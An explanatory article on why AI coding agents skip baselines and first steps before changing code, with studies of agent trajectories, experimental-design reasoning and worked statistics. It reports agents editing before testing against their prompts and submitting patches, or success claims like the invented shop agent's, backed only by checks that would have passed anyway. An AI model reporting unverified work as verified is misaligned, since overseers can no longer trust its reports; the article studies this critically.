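# Why AI agents skip baselines and first steps before making changes

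## What does it mean to skip a baseline or a first step?

Skipping a baseline means changing a system without first measuring its current state. AI agents that repair code, speed up programs, run experiments or operate live systems often do this. They also skip other first steps they were told to take, for example by starting on a fix when asked to reproduce the bug first. Human engineers have the same habit and have spent decades writing rules against it, so most of the vocabulary for it comes from software engineering rather than AI research.

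### Agents and their records

The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model picks the next tool. It only produces text, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. It writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to write the next request. That software is called the harness, and it also supplies the tools and the instructions. Some researchers call it a framework or a scaffold, as Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) do in *Beyond Resolution Rates*.

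A trajectory is the full record of one agent run. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) break each step into a thought (the reasoning the model writes out), an action (the tool call) and a result (what the tool returned). Checking whether an agent measured before it edited requires the trajectory, because the finished code can be identical either way.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to time a slow order-history page, find out why it is slow, and fix it. The agent takes four steps.

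1. The agent opens the file that builds the page, and the harness returns the code.
2. The agent finds a database query that runs once for every order and rewrites it to run once for the whole page.
3. The agent loads the page and times it. The harness returns 0.8 seconds.
4. The agent reports that it has fixed the slow query and that the page now loads in 0.8 seconds.

Everything in that report may be true, apart from the word "slow". But the developer asked for a timing from before the edit, and the agent took one only afterward. The page may already have been loading in 0.8 seconds, and the delay that customers complain about may come from an image server that the agent never looked at.

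### Baselines, reproductions and rules about order

A baseline is a measurement of the system before a change, taken with the same method that will be used afterwards. A customer's complaint that a page "takes ages" is not a baseline because it isn't a measurement. A timing from the live server isn't one either if the later timing comes from a developer's laptop. *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the conference organiser AI Engineer, defines the starting state to include uncommitted edits, tool and library versions, configuration, and the services the program needs. It advises running identical checks on the old and new versions under matching conditions. If the old version passes and the new one fails, the change is the likely cause. If both fail in the same way, the cause is something they share. If nobody can test the old version, there is no baseline, and nobody can tell whether the change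 improved anything.

For a bug, the baseline is usually a reproduction, which means making the reported error happen on the unmodified code. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a widely used agent of that name, uses the word in this sense. A reproduction can be a throwaway script, a few clicks in a browser, or a permanent automated test. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google, calls such a test a bug reproduction test and defines it as one that fails because of the bug and passes once the bug is fixed.

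Benchmarks call this a fail-to-pass test. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, gives agents real problem reports from 12 Python projects. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes how SWE-bench's scoring uses fail-to-pass tests to confirm the repair and pass-to-pass tests to confirm that nothing else broke. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), every test that failed before the change must now pass, and every test that passed before must still pass. Both labels depend on two runs, one on the old code and one on the new, so a test that has only run on the new code could be either kind, or useless.

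An ordering constraint is a rule that one action may happen only after another is complete, such as "Time the page before you edit anything." Cheng and colleagues set a stricter one, requiring their agent to write a reproduction test, run it to confirm that it failed, and only then write the fix. In a separate condition they required the fix before the test, so an ordering constraint doesn't always put measurement first. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems (2025)* represents the expected order as a sequence of phases, so that a program can check for trajectories that depart from it. For SWE-agent, the phases are locating the fault, patching it, and validating the patch.

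A model may or may not follow a constraint written in its instructions. AI Engineer makes this point about AGENTS.md, a file where projects keep build commands and conventions for agents, describing it as guidance rather than enforcement. A gate, by contrast, is software that blocks an action until the constraint is met. For example, a harness could reject every edit to the page until its log contains a timing.

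### Omitted, late and ignored

"The agent skipped the baseline" can describe three different faults, and it helps to give them separate names.

An **omitted step** is one the agent never takes. In the shop example, the agent rewrites the query and reports success without loading the page. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a similar real run on a one-line bug in the web framework Django. They compare two agents that share a harness, SWE-agent. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several checks and solved the task in 37 actions. The agent with GPT-4, a much older model, took 36 actions. It found the right file and edited it many times, but it produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

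Sometimes an agent skips a first step because its designers left it out. Bouzenia and Pradel note that the first version of AutoCodeRover, an agent with a fixed search-and-repair routine, typically had no step for reproducing the bug or running tests; a later extension added both. A fixed routine can also ensure that the step happens. Ceka and colleagues studied agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o and found that those with a fixed sequence of subtasks wrote a reproduction for every task. Agents that let the model choose each next action did so on fewer than 80% of tasks, except OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

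A **late step** is one the agent takes only after making the change, as in the first version of the shop example. Lateness is easy to miss when counting how often agents "test", because the agent did run a measurement and the number is real. When Cheng and colleagues asked an agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro for both a fix and a test and left the order open, it edited a test file first in only about 25% of the runs in which it edited anything. In the other runs it changed the program first and either wrote the test afterwards or never wrote one, so the figure doesn't separate late tests from missing ones.

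An agent that skips a baseline or first step can sometimes do it later. Version control keeps the old code, so the shop's agent could restore the old query, time the page and then put the new query back. Similarly, Google's repair system automatically runs the test from an agent's patch on the buggy code and rejects the patch if the test does not fail there. These checks are possible because the old code still exists, whereas an agent that has restarted a hung server can no longer inspect it in its hung state.

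An **ignored result** is harder to detect. For example, an agent times the page before changing it, as instructed, and finds that it takes 4 seconds, of which the database accounts for 0.05. It then rewrites the database query anyway. A checker that only compares the order of actions would pass this run, because the agent took the measurement before making the change.

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled by hand how each result related to the next thought and the next action in 120 trajectories from three agents. Two of their labels apply here. "No influence" means the next move takes no account of the result. "Misinterpretation" means the agent misreads the result, as when an error output is followed by the thought that the bug was fixed. For RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, results had no influence on the next action in 0.9% of cases in successful runs and 6.5% in failed ones. Those figures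 cover results of every kind, not just baselines, and include only about ten successful runs, so they are better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is.

Writing a reproduction script that doesn't trigger the bug also counts as skipping a first step. Ceka and colleagues examined tasks on which two agents, Agentless and SWE-agent, had produced a patch. The agents had written a reproduction script for the great majority of these tasks, but the scripts triggered the bug only 41–57% of the time. If a script runs without an error on the unfixed code, either the script is wrong or the bug is not what the report describes. An agent that goes straight on to the fix ignores that information.

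If the timing in the shop had put 3.9 of the 4 seconds in the database, the agent would have made the same edit, and the edit would have been right. A baseline informed the work only if a different number would have led to a different action, and you can rarely tell that from a single trajectory. An ignored result is visible only when it conflicts with the action. A script can count omitted and late steps fairly well, but finding ignored results usually takes a reader.

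### Where the expectation comes from

Nobody invented these standards for agents. Five older habits stand behind them.

The most familiar first step is to reproduce a bug before fixing it. The instructions that come with SWE-agent, which Mehtiyev and Assunção reprint, list the steps in order: read the relevant code, write and run a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script, then think about edge cases. Test-driven development takes the same idea further. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison recommends that agents follow its strict form, which means writing the tests, confirming that they fail, and only then writing the code that makes them pass.

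Developers often don't follow this norm, though. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which developers mostly wrote their tests after finishing the implementation. They also counted human fixes for one common kind of crash at Google in 2024 and found that 39% included any change to a test. A developer who writes no test may still have watched the program crash first, so this figure doesn't measure how many reproduced the bug. An agent that fixes first and tests later is doing roughly what many human developers do.

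Another habit is to run the existing tests before editing. In *First run the tests*, Willison starts every session on an existing project by asking the agent to do this. Willison's reasons mostly concern what happens afterwards: the agent has to work out how to run the tests, learns roughly how large the project is, and becomes more likely to test its own changes. The run also produces a baseline. If three tests were already failing, the trajectory records this, and nobody will blame the new edit for those failures.

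Old code often has no tests to run. *Working Effectively With Legacy Code* (Feathers, 2002), the standard treatment of that situation, recommends finding the places that need to change, finding a narrow interface through which any effect of the change must pass, covering that interface with tests, and only then making the change. The tests compare the code's behavior with what it "did yesterday, not … any external standard". Feathers later called this technique characterization testing. *Characterization Testing* illustrates the simple procedure with a function that seems to strip web-page tags out of text. The programmer writes a test named "x" that asserts the function returns nothing when given the words "plain text". The test fails, and the failure message contains the real output, "plain text". The programmer pastes that output into the test as the expected value and gives the test a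 proper name.

Writing a characterization test feels like cheating, as Feathers admits, because the test cannot show whether the code is right. *empirical characterization testing* (2025) also stresses that the recorded behaviour need not be correct or desirable. The test is useful because it reveals when that behaviour changes. Feathers describes fixing a "bug" and then hearing from users who had relied on the old behaviour. A characterization test would not have settled who was right, but it would have flagged the change before users reported it.

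In performance work, the equivalent step is to profile the program before optimising it. A profiler runs the program and records how much time each part takes. In the shop, the agent could have run one with a single command and seen whether the query was worth rewriting.

Experimental researchers are expected to run the unmodified method before the new one. Andrej Karpathy's guide for machine-learning practitioners, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, says this matters in practice because a neural network that is set up incorrectly often raises no error and just performs slightly worse. The guide therefore recommends inspecting the data closely before touching the network code. The next steps are to train a model too simple to get wrong and to check that it does worse with blank inputs than with real data. For the first serious run, the guide recommends copying the simplest well-performing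 design from the most closely related paper, then adding custom ideas one at a time and checking that each brings the expected gain.

### When there is nothing to measure

An agent that writes a new file from scratch has no earlier behaviour to record. Red/green development still applies, since a new test should fail before the code exists, but that failure mainly shows that the test can fail. If the new file plugs into an existing program, the rest of that program does have earlier behaviour to record, so its tests are worth running before the agent adds the file.

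Feathers allows that when a system has never gone into use, no one depends on what it currently does, so a programmer can often restructure it first and add tests along the way. Very small edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, also need little preparation. Sometimes the baseline already exists. Google's instructions told the agent to use the reproduction test in the bug report if there was one, and to write a new test only if there was not.

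An agent can skip a step and still get the right answer. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents, including one that paired the harness Trae with the model Doubao. That agent spent about 0.1% of its steps running tests or other checks, before or after its edits, but still resolved 78% of the tasks, close to the best score in the group.

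## Why is a change hard to verify without a measurement taken before it?

The Trae agent that hardly tested anything still resolved 78% of its tasks, but nobody could have told from its own records which patches worked. Identifying them required the benchmark's hidden tests, which the benchmark's makers had already run on both the old code and the corrected code. Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests, so whoever accepts a patch has to rely on the evidence the agent collected.

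Evidence that a change worked has to show a difference. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard text on experimental method, defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people, at the same time, without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual. For example, one infant cannot both follow a special diet and not follow it. An experimenter can only look for a good substitute for the counterfactual. For a change to software, the obvious substitute is the old version, measured in the same way.

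An agent that measures only after a change has no earlier measurement to compare with the result. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley write this design as "X O", where X is the change and O is an observation, and judge it "of almost no scientific value". They point out that people who use it still make a comparison, but between a careful measurement and something they casually noticed and remember. In the shop example, the agent compares its 0.8 seconds with a customer's "takes ages".

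### When a passing test counts

A passing check is evidence for a bug fix only if the check would have failed without the fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) illustrates this with a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings. An agent edits the routine, then writes a test that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the buggy routine already returned a string. The agent has learned that its edit didn't break the output type, but not whether it fixed the bug.

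Suppose a team hands an agent 100 bug reports. Twenty are stale because someone has already fixed the bug but nobody closed the report. The agent writes a patch and a test for every report. It fixes 60 of the 80 live bugs, but 30% of its tests pass whether or not the bug is there.

| | Reports | Test passes after the patch | Test fails before the patch and passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bug, fixed | 60 | 60 | 42 |
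| Live bug, not fixed | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Stale report | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 42 |

If the agent runs its tests only after patching, it will report 86 verified fixes, but only 60 of them, about 70%, fixed anything. If the team also requires each test to fail beforehand, 42 patches remain, and all of them are real fixes. This stricter rule leaves another 18 real fixes unconfirmed, because their tests missed the bug and so passed on the old code as well. Tests also passed both times for the 6 undetected failures and the 20 stale reports, which brings the total to 44 patches. The test results cannot separate these three groups, so someone has to write better tests or read the code. If the agent runs its tests before patching, it will know which 44 reports need that attention before it changes anything.

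Better tests alone would raise the share of real fixes among the passes only from 70% to 75%, because even if every test caught its bug, 20 of the 80 passes would still belong to stale reports. Stale reports cause most of the false passes in this example. Without them, 60 of 66 passes would be real fixes, or 91%, even with the same weak tests. A team that keeps its bug tracker up to date therefore has less to gain from the rule. The 30% miss rate is lower than the rate for the older models that Ceka and colleagues studied, whose reproduction scripts failed to trigger the bug about half the time. With a 50% miss rate, the rule would confirm only 30 of the 60 real fixes.

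Xu and Wu measured how often agents' passing checks would also have passed before the change. They recorded every check an agent ran after its first edit, then replayed it on the original buggy code, the agent's patched code and the developers' own fix. With gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, on 110 Python tasks, they could compare 2,548 passing checks. Of these, 46.0% also passed on the original code, which made them uninformative. Runs often mixed informative and uninformative checks, so a smaller share of runs relied entirely on uninformative ones. When the agent got no extra prompting, 23.8% of runs ended with a submitted patch that had only uninformative passes behind it. On a shared set of 20 tasks, this happened in 40.5% of runs with a second model, gpt-5.6-terra, and 18.9% with gpt-5.6-sol.

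These figures leave out anything the agent ran before its first edit, so they may overstate the problem, although an agent that reproduced the bug and then reran the same script on its patch would get credit for the rerun. Adding the type of evidence to a statistical model also improved its predictions of which patches the benchmark accepted, raising its score from 0.521 to 0.694 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This correlation doesn't show that better checks caused better patches.

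### What a failure beforehand leaves open

In the invented example, all 42 confirmed fixes are real because the example assumes that any test that fails on the old code does so because of the bug. Real tests can fail for other reasons. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a missing import that crashed the test framework before any test ran. The patch supplied the import, and all 21 tests then passed, but the earlier crash gave no evidence about the behaviour those tests check. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) found a similar test for a bug in Django's database queries. It failed on the old code only because a name it used had not been imported there. An agent should therefore check that the failure message matches the symptom in the bug report.

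A test can also fit one patch too closely. Xu and Wu found that 26.9% of the checks that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version failed on the developers' fix. A team that kept such a check as an acceptance test would reject a correct repair.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test may cover only one example of what the software should do. A patch can get that example right and break something elsewhere, so they want reports to give the result for the bug separately from the result for existing behaviour. Ceka and colleagues counted patches that passed the agent's own reproduction script but failed the benchmark's tests. These made up 17–26% of patched tasks for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed routine. The problem also occurs with newer models. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B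 often ran the test file that would hold the benchmark's hidden tests, but 28% of the patches that passed its checks there failed the hidden tests.

Some bugs never get a failing test. *StatePortal* (2026) cites earlier work in which attempts to derive one from a bug report's text succeeded for at most about a third of real issues. It adds that such tests are hardest to get for defects that appear only on the screen. The baseline for those defects may have to be a screenshot.

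### Old failures and new ones

Suppose an agent edits a project, runs its full test suite, and sees seven failures. Without a list of the tests that failed before the edit, the edit could have caused any number of them, from zero to seven. If the earlier list has five tests and all five are among the seven, the edit probably broke the other two.

Before an edit, the agent has to record the names of the failing tests. If it records only that seven tests failed, seven failures afterwards look harmless, but the edit may have fixed three tests and broken three others.

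An agent that finds failures after a change should not assume they were there before it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of requests on the same code. For every model tested, the most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that had worked, which accounted for 37–55% of first failures. Usually the agent had built the broken feature itself, in response to an earlier request that was no longer in its conversation. Most of the tests that caught this were hidden from the agent. A list of earlier failures would not have revealed those breakages, because it only helps with behaviour that the project's visible tests cover.

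Tests that fail after a change are sometimes unrelated to it. *ANTE* (2026) includes a run in which an agent noted that 13 tests failed without its change, all because of network errors, and concluded at step 26 of 27 that it had introduced no new failures. If it had known about those 13 failures at the start, it would not have had to work out later whether its change had caused them.

### Other explanations for a difference

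Measuring before and after a change is what Campbell and Stanley call the one-group pretest-posttest design, written "O X O". They consider it worth doing when nothing better is possible, but use it as their "bad example" because other things can also happen between the two observations. Shadish and colleagues list much the same threats to validity nearly forty years later, and most of them apply to software.

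The most obvious threat is another event, which textbooks call history. Campbell and Stanley's example is a 1940 classroom study of Nazi propaganda. France fell while the students were reading the material, and its fall seems more likely than the reading to have changed their attitudes. In the shop, a colleague might restart the image server between the agent's two timings.

Drift can happen without any event. Pupils grow older and more tired over a school year, which textbooks call maturation. A computer's caches fill up, its database tables gain rows, and its processor slows as it heats up.

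Regression to the mean is harder to notice. People often pick a case for treatment because its score is extreme, and an extreme score is usually due in part to luck that won't repeat. Campbell and Stanley use made-up test results with an average of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between the first test and the second. Pupils who score 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, halfway back to the mean, although nobody has taught them anything. Developers, too, ask for help when things are at their worst. Suppose a page usually loads in 2 seconds, the complaint arrives during an hour when it takes 4, and load times have the same correlation of 0.5 from that hour to the next measurement. The expected time at the next measurement is

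2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3 seconds.

Any edit made between a slow hour and the return to normal speed will seem to have saved a second, even if the edit was useless. A single baseline taken during the slow hour makes this worse, and the remedy is to measure at several ordinary times as well.

The measuring instrument may also change. In a psychology study, a spring in the instrument might loosen with use. An agent can change its own instrument by editing the timing script or upgrading the test tool halfway through. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair benchmark for the language PHP in which the patched interpreter helped to judge its own tests. Shadish and colleagues advise researchers not to switch instruments during a study or, if they must, to keep the old one alongside the new and calibrate one against the other.

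Finally, the first measurement can affect the second. Weighing people at the start of a diet study may be enough to make them eat less. Loading a web page once may fill a cache, so the second load is faster regardless of what the agent did in between. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) reports a case from Catch2, a testing framework, in which an agent added four tests for a bug. All four failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But another Catch2 test, which compares the suite's total output with a saved copy, failed even with the correct fix in place because the new tests had changed the totals.

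Other causes are less of a problem when the system being tested is isolated. Campbell and Stanley accept the before-and-after design for much work in physics laboratories, where experimenters can shut out most other influences. A small test that runs in a container (a sealed copy of the program and everything it needs) comes close to those conditions, particularly if the two runs are seconds apart. A live website with real customers is more like the classroom, where outside influences are harder to shut out. But an agent can often undo a software change and measure again, which is harder to do in a classroom. If the page slows down when the agent restores the old query and speeds up when it puts the new one back, the query is probably the cause, because anything else would have had to start and stop at the same times as the edits.

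### Timings that vary

Even in perfect isolation, two timings of the same program differ. Suppose single timings of a function scatter with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds (ms). The agent times it *n* times before the edit and *n* times after, and compares the averages. Each average has a variance of 25/*n*. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 50/*n*, so its standard error is

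√(50/*n*) = 5 × √(2/*n*) ms.

The standard error of the difference is 7.1 ms with one run on each side of the edit and 2.2 ms with ten. Even if the edit did nothing, the measured difference would typically be about that large.

Suppose the agent reports a saving of 6 ms. If the timings follow a bell curve, an edit that has no effect on speed would appear to save at least that much about one time in five with one run before the edit and one after. With ten runs before and ten after, this would happen less than one time in 250. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so confirming a small improvement takes many runs.

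Extra runs after the edit cannot make up for too few baseline runs. With *a* runs before and *b* runs after, the standard error is 5 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*) ms. One run before and a hundred after gives 5.02 ms, and more runs afterward cannot bring it below 5 ms. Campbell and Stanley make the same point when they ask for similar care and precision on both sides of a comparison.

Repeating the runs doesn't protect against drift either. On a machine that heats up, each run might take 0.5 ms longer than the one before. If the agent times the old version ten times and then the new version ten times, the new one will look 5 ms slower on average, even if the two are identical. If the agent alternates between them, the false difference shrinks to 0.5 ms.

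### Measuring the old version afterwards

A developer might fairly object that version control keeps the old code, so the agent can edit first and measure the old version later if anyone asks.

For code, the old version can usually still be measured after the change. Xu and Wu's method relies entirely on this, and their replays on the buggy code took a median of only 11 seconds per agent run. Late results can also help the agent. When the researchers' software told gpt-5.6-sol whether each passing check also passed on the old code, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative passes, compared with 21.4% when it got a general reminder to think about its evidence. Measuring late can even be better when conditions drift, because an agent that runs the old and new versions back to back compares them on the same machine in the same state, which it can't do with a timing from the previous morning.

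Even so, going back to old code doesn't always work. Xu and Wu could not make the comparison for 9.9% of the checks they recorded. Some tests, for example, called functions that existed only in the agent's patch, and others needed temporary files that were gone. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast different correct patches run, lists cases it could not measure because a package host was blocked or an outside service had shut down. Other tests worked only if an earlier test had left certain rows in the database. An agent that goes back after ten minutes will rarely find that an outside service has closed, but it can easily run into leftover state. The old version may also never have been in version control, if the agent edited on top of the developer's uncommitted work.

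Restoring the old code to take the measurement later doesn't work when the change affects things outside the code. Suppose the shop's agent adds an index to the orders table, empties the cache and restarts the web server. Restoring the old source files won't undo any of this. The agent can drop the index, and a backup can bring back lost rows, but neither will restore what was in the cache, the requests that were waiting, or the customers who were on the site at the time. If nobody timed the page under those conditions, it is too late to get that measurement.

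An agent that takes its baseline late can also choose its measure after seeing the results, even if it can restore the old version perfectly. A page can be measured in many ways, such as average load time, the slowest 5% of loads, memory use and number of queries. Suppose an edit does nothing, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the agent looks through all ten, picks the one that looks best and only then measures the old version on it, the before-and-after numbers it reports will be accurate but give little evidence that the edit helped.

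If an agent writes a test after the patch, the test may miss faults because the agent has already seen the patch. A 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, cited by Xu and Wu, found that tests written after exposure to a faulty implementation caught fewer faults than tests written independently.

Taking the baseline first commits the agent to a measure before it knows which one will look good. The agent can still take ten baselines and report only the most favorable one, so the record should include every measurement it took.

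### What a baseline record contains

A usable record lets someone else repeat the old measurement and judge whether a later difference is larger than the noise. A record for the shop's slow page might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Commit identifier, a copy of any unsaved edits, versions of the database and libraries | Nobody can rebuild the page that the agent measured |
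| Command | The exact timing script and page address, saved before the edit | The later measurement may time something else |
| Environment | Machine, settings, copy of the data, whether the cache was empty, other load on the server | A faster machine or a full cache looks like a faster query |
| Number of runs | Ten, after one warm-up run that doesn't count | Nobody can calculate the standard error |
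| Spread | Average 4.0 seconds, standard deviation 0.2, with all ten timings | Nobody can tell a small improvement from noise |

For a test suite, the equivalent of the spread is each test's result, recorded by name over more than one run. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to record skipped tests, errors and timeouts as well as passes and failures, and to keep the logs. A "success" from the test command isn't enough, because the command can also report success when the important test was skipped. For a bug, the record should also include the failure message, so readers can check that the test failed for the right reason.

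Repeating a measurement on unchanged code shows whether it can serve as a baseline. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looked for unnecessary parts of patches by removing pieces of code and checking whether anything broke. Before removing anything, it required the agent's own test command to pass twice in a row on the complete patch, with the same number of passing tests each time and at least one test. Of 2,945 patches, 450 did not meet that standard, and the study left them unchanged because it could not have determined whether a removal had broken anything.

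## Do coding agents test before they edit, and do those that do succeed more often?

When users tell coding agents to test before editing, the agents usually do, and those runs succeed somewhat more often than runs that start with an edit. Establishing whether the testing causes the success is much harder, because an easy task or a strong model could produce the same pattern.

### How often agents test first

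The largest count comes from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a dataset of 258,134 agent runs that the company generated to train other models. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced all the runs in the OpenHands harness, working on 51,201 tasks from three collections. A later blog analysis reports 413,278 runs because it counts the 155,144 successful runs twice, since the dataset also supplies them as a separate set.

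The analysts checked whether each run had executed a test before its first code edit.

| Task collection | Successful runs that tested first | Failed runs that tested first |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| SWE-smith | 88.0% | 85.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 58.6% | 54.2% |

In the SWE-rebench collection, 58% of all runs succeeded. Combined with the table, that implies that about 59% of runs that tested first succeeded, compared with about 46% of runs that edited first. In R2E-Gym the rates are closer, at about 65% and 61%.

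In every run, the agent was prompted to run the project's tests, explore the code, write and run a script that reproduces the bug, and only then implement a fix, in that order. These figures therefore don't show what the model does without such instructions. Agents edited before testing, contrary to the prompt, in about 11% of SWE-rebench runs and 43% of R2E-Gym runs. The other runs count as testing first even if no test before the edit triggered the bug.

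*CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair software with a graphical interface, applies a stricter standard, which is whether the agent observed the relevant behaviour before its first edit. In one setting, agents edited code in 116 runs. They observed the behaviour first in 83 of those runs and did not in 32, and the order was unclear in the remaining run.

*Trajectory shapes*, a blog post from the software company nilenso, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, using 730 runs of each model from October 2025. Sonnet first edited the source code about 35% of the way through a run, and GPT-5 about 50%. nilenso concludes that Sonnet starts editing early and works things out as it goes, while GPT-5 reads first and then tries to fix the bug in one go.

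However, Sonnet's runs averaged 77.5 steps and GPT-5's averaged 59.5. On those averages, Sonnet made its first edit at roughly step 27 and GPT-5 at roughly step 30. The two models did about the same amount of work before editing, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet doing more afterwards.

nilenso also reports that about 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no verification at all. That sounds damning, but nilenso counts reproduction scripts in a separate category, and GPT-5 ran them 1,067 times to Sonnet's 375. The figures also leave out tool calls that failed, which made up about a fifth of GPT-5's steps. Among those were 759 attempts to run a script and 155 attempts to run a test suite. Some of the 40% may therefore have tried to check something and failed. Sonnet's record has the opposite problem. It created 2,633 files with names such as "test_something", and nilenso counts these as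 verification even if Sonnet wrote one to reproduce the bug before touching the code.

### Better habits or better models?

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for habits that go with success in 9,374 runs by 19 agents, which combined 8 harnesses with 14 models. Nearly all the agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench checked by human developers. They calculated each agent's average behaviour and the share of tasks it solved, then compared how the agents ranked on each using a correlation, rho, that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

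| Habit | Correlation with share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

The two extremes were an agent with Claude Opus 4.5, which made its first edit at about step 9 and solved nearly 80% of tasks, and an agent with Claude 3 Opus, which began by editing and solved 15%.

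But Claude Opus 4.5 is a far stronger model than Claude 3 Opus. Each correlation is calculated across agents, so it rests on 19 data points, and a stronger model may both wait longer and solve more tasks without the waiting having any effect. In an invented example, a weak model solves 30% of its tasks and a strong one solves 75%, whether or not they wait. The weak model waits in 20 of its 100 runs and the strong one in 90 of its 100. When all the runs are pooled, those that waited succeed 67% of the time and the others 35%, only because most of the runs that waited came from the strong model.

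The two runs on a Django bug described earlier are weak evidence for the same reason. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug first, while GPT-4 never ran the project's tests. But in the harness both runs used, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 67% of all tasks and GPT-4 solved 23%, and only three agents in the study failed to fix this bug. The runs illustrate two ways of working, but the difference between the models is enough to explain the result.

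Comparing runs in which the same agent did and didn't wait before editing would avoid this problem, but the agents barely varied. Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted the habits of six agents against the size of the required patch and found nearly flat lines. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on both small and large tasks, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5 on both. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation whatever the size of the patch, and weak ones spent 12–19%. They conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy instead of adapting to the task. An agent's habits are therefore almost as fixed as its model, so data like these can hardly separate the effects of the two.

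The Trae agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no validation, which shows that a capable model can do well without it. SWE-agent with GPT-4 used 13% of its steps for validation, over a hundred times Trae's share, and solved less than a third as many tasks. Skipping the first step does less harm on the benchmark than it would at work, because the benchmark contains no stale bug reports.

nilenso's two models even go against the correlation. GPT-5 edited later, by either way of counting, and solved 36.3% of the tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.7%. Two models can't refute a trend across 19, particularly when one of them was struggling with its tools, but waiting clearly doesn't guarantee a better score.

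*Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Ceka study, makes a stronger claim for reproducing bugs. It merges the recorded steps of five agents into one diagram and identifies three core components: finding the faulty code, writing a patch, and writing a test that reproduces the bug, without which an agent can't reliably judge its patch.

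The five agents' scores don't test that claim, though. The MASAI agent created its tests early, while SWE-agent and OpenHands usually created theirs after the patch. MASAI solved 47% of the easiest tasks, about the same as SWE-agent, and OpenHands solved 73%. But MASAI ran on GPT-4o and the other two on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model could again account for the difference.

### Comparing runs on the same task

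Task difficulty can distort these comparisons as badly as model strength can. All 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and cause more failures, so the first comparison mostly reflected task difficulty.

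Comparing different agents on the same task reintroduces differences in model strength, since the agents that solve a task others fail are usually the stronger ones. CoderForge-Preview avoids both problems. Together AI had the same model attempt each task four or eight times, with the same harness and prompt, and on thousands of tasks some attempts succeeded and others failed.

The blog analysis used these mixed tasks to calculate what its authors call concordance. The procedure has four steps.

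1. Choose a yes-or-no feature that might predict failure, such as "fewer than 40% of the shell commands in the first 30% of the run were tests".
2. On each task with at least one success and one failure, pair every successful run with every failed run.
3. Drop the pairs in which both runs have the feature or neither does, since they can't favour either answer.
4. Among the remaining pairs, calculate the share in which the failed run is the one with the feature.

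If the feature has nothing to do with success, concordance should be about 50%. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task five times and fails three times, which makes 15 pairs of one successful and one failed run. One of the successes and two of the failures had few early tests. Only the failed run had few tests in eight pairs, and only the successful run did in one. The other six pairs are excluded because their two runs don't differ on this feature. Concordance for this task is 8 out of 9, or 89%.

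The SWE-rebench collection had 12,286 pairs in which a successful and a failed attempt at the same task differed in how much they tested early. The successful attempt had tested more in 56.3% of those pairs, which is a modest advantage. The number of pairs overstates the evidence, because pairs from one task reuse the same runs, as the 15 pairs from eight runs did.

Three other features scored higher than early testing in the analysts' results, although the analysts call early testing the single strongest predictor of success. In the first 30% of a run, editing three or more files had a concordance with failure of 63.7%, repeating an identical command had 59.6%, and running more than five shell commands that weren't tests had 57.5%. An agent that edits files all over a project probably hasn't located the bug, which may also explain why it runs few useful tests. Comparing runs of the same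 model on the same task doesn't rule this out, because the agent may happen to work out the bug sooner in one run than in another, and then both test it and fix it.

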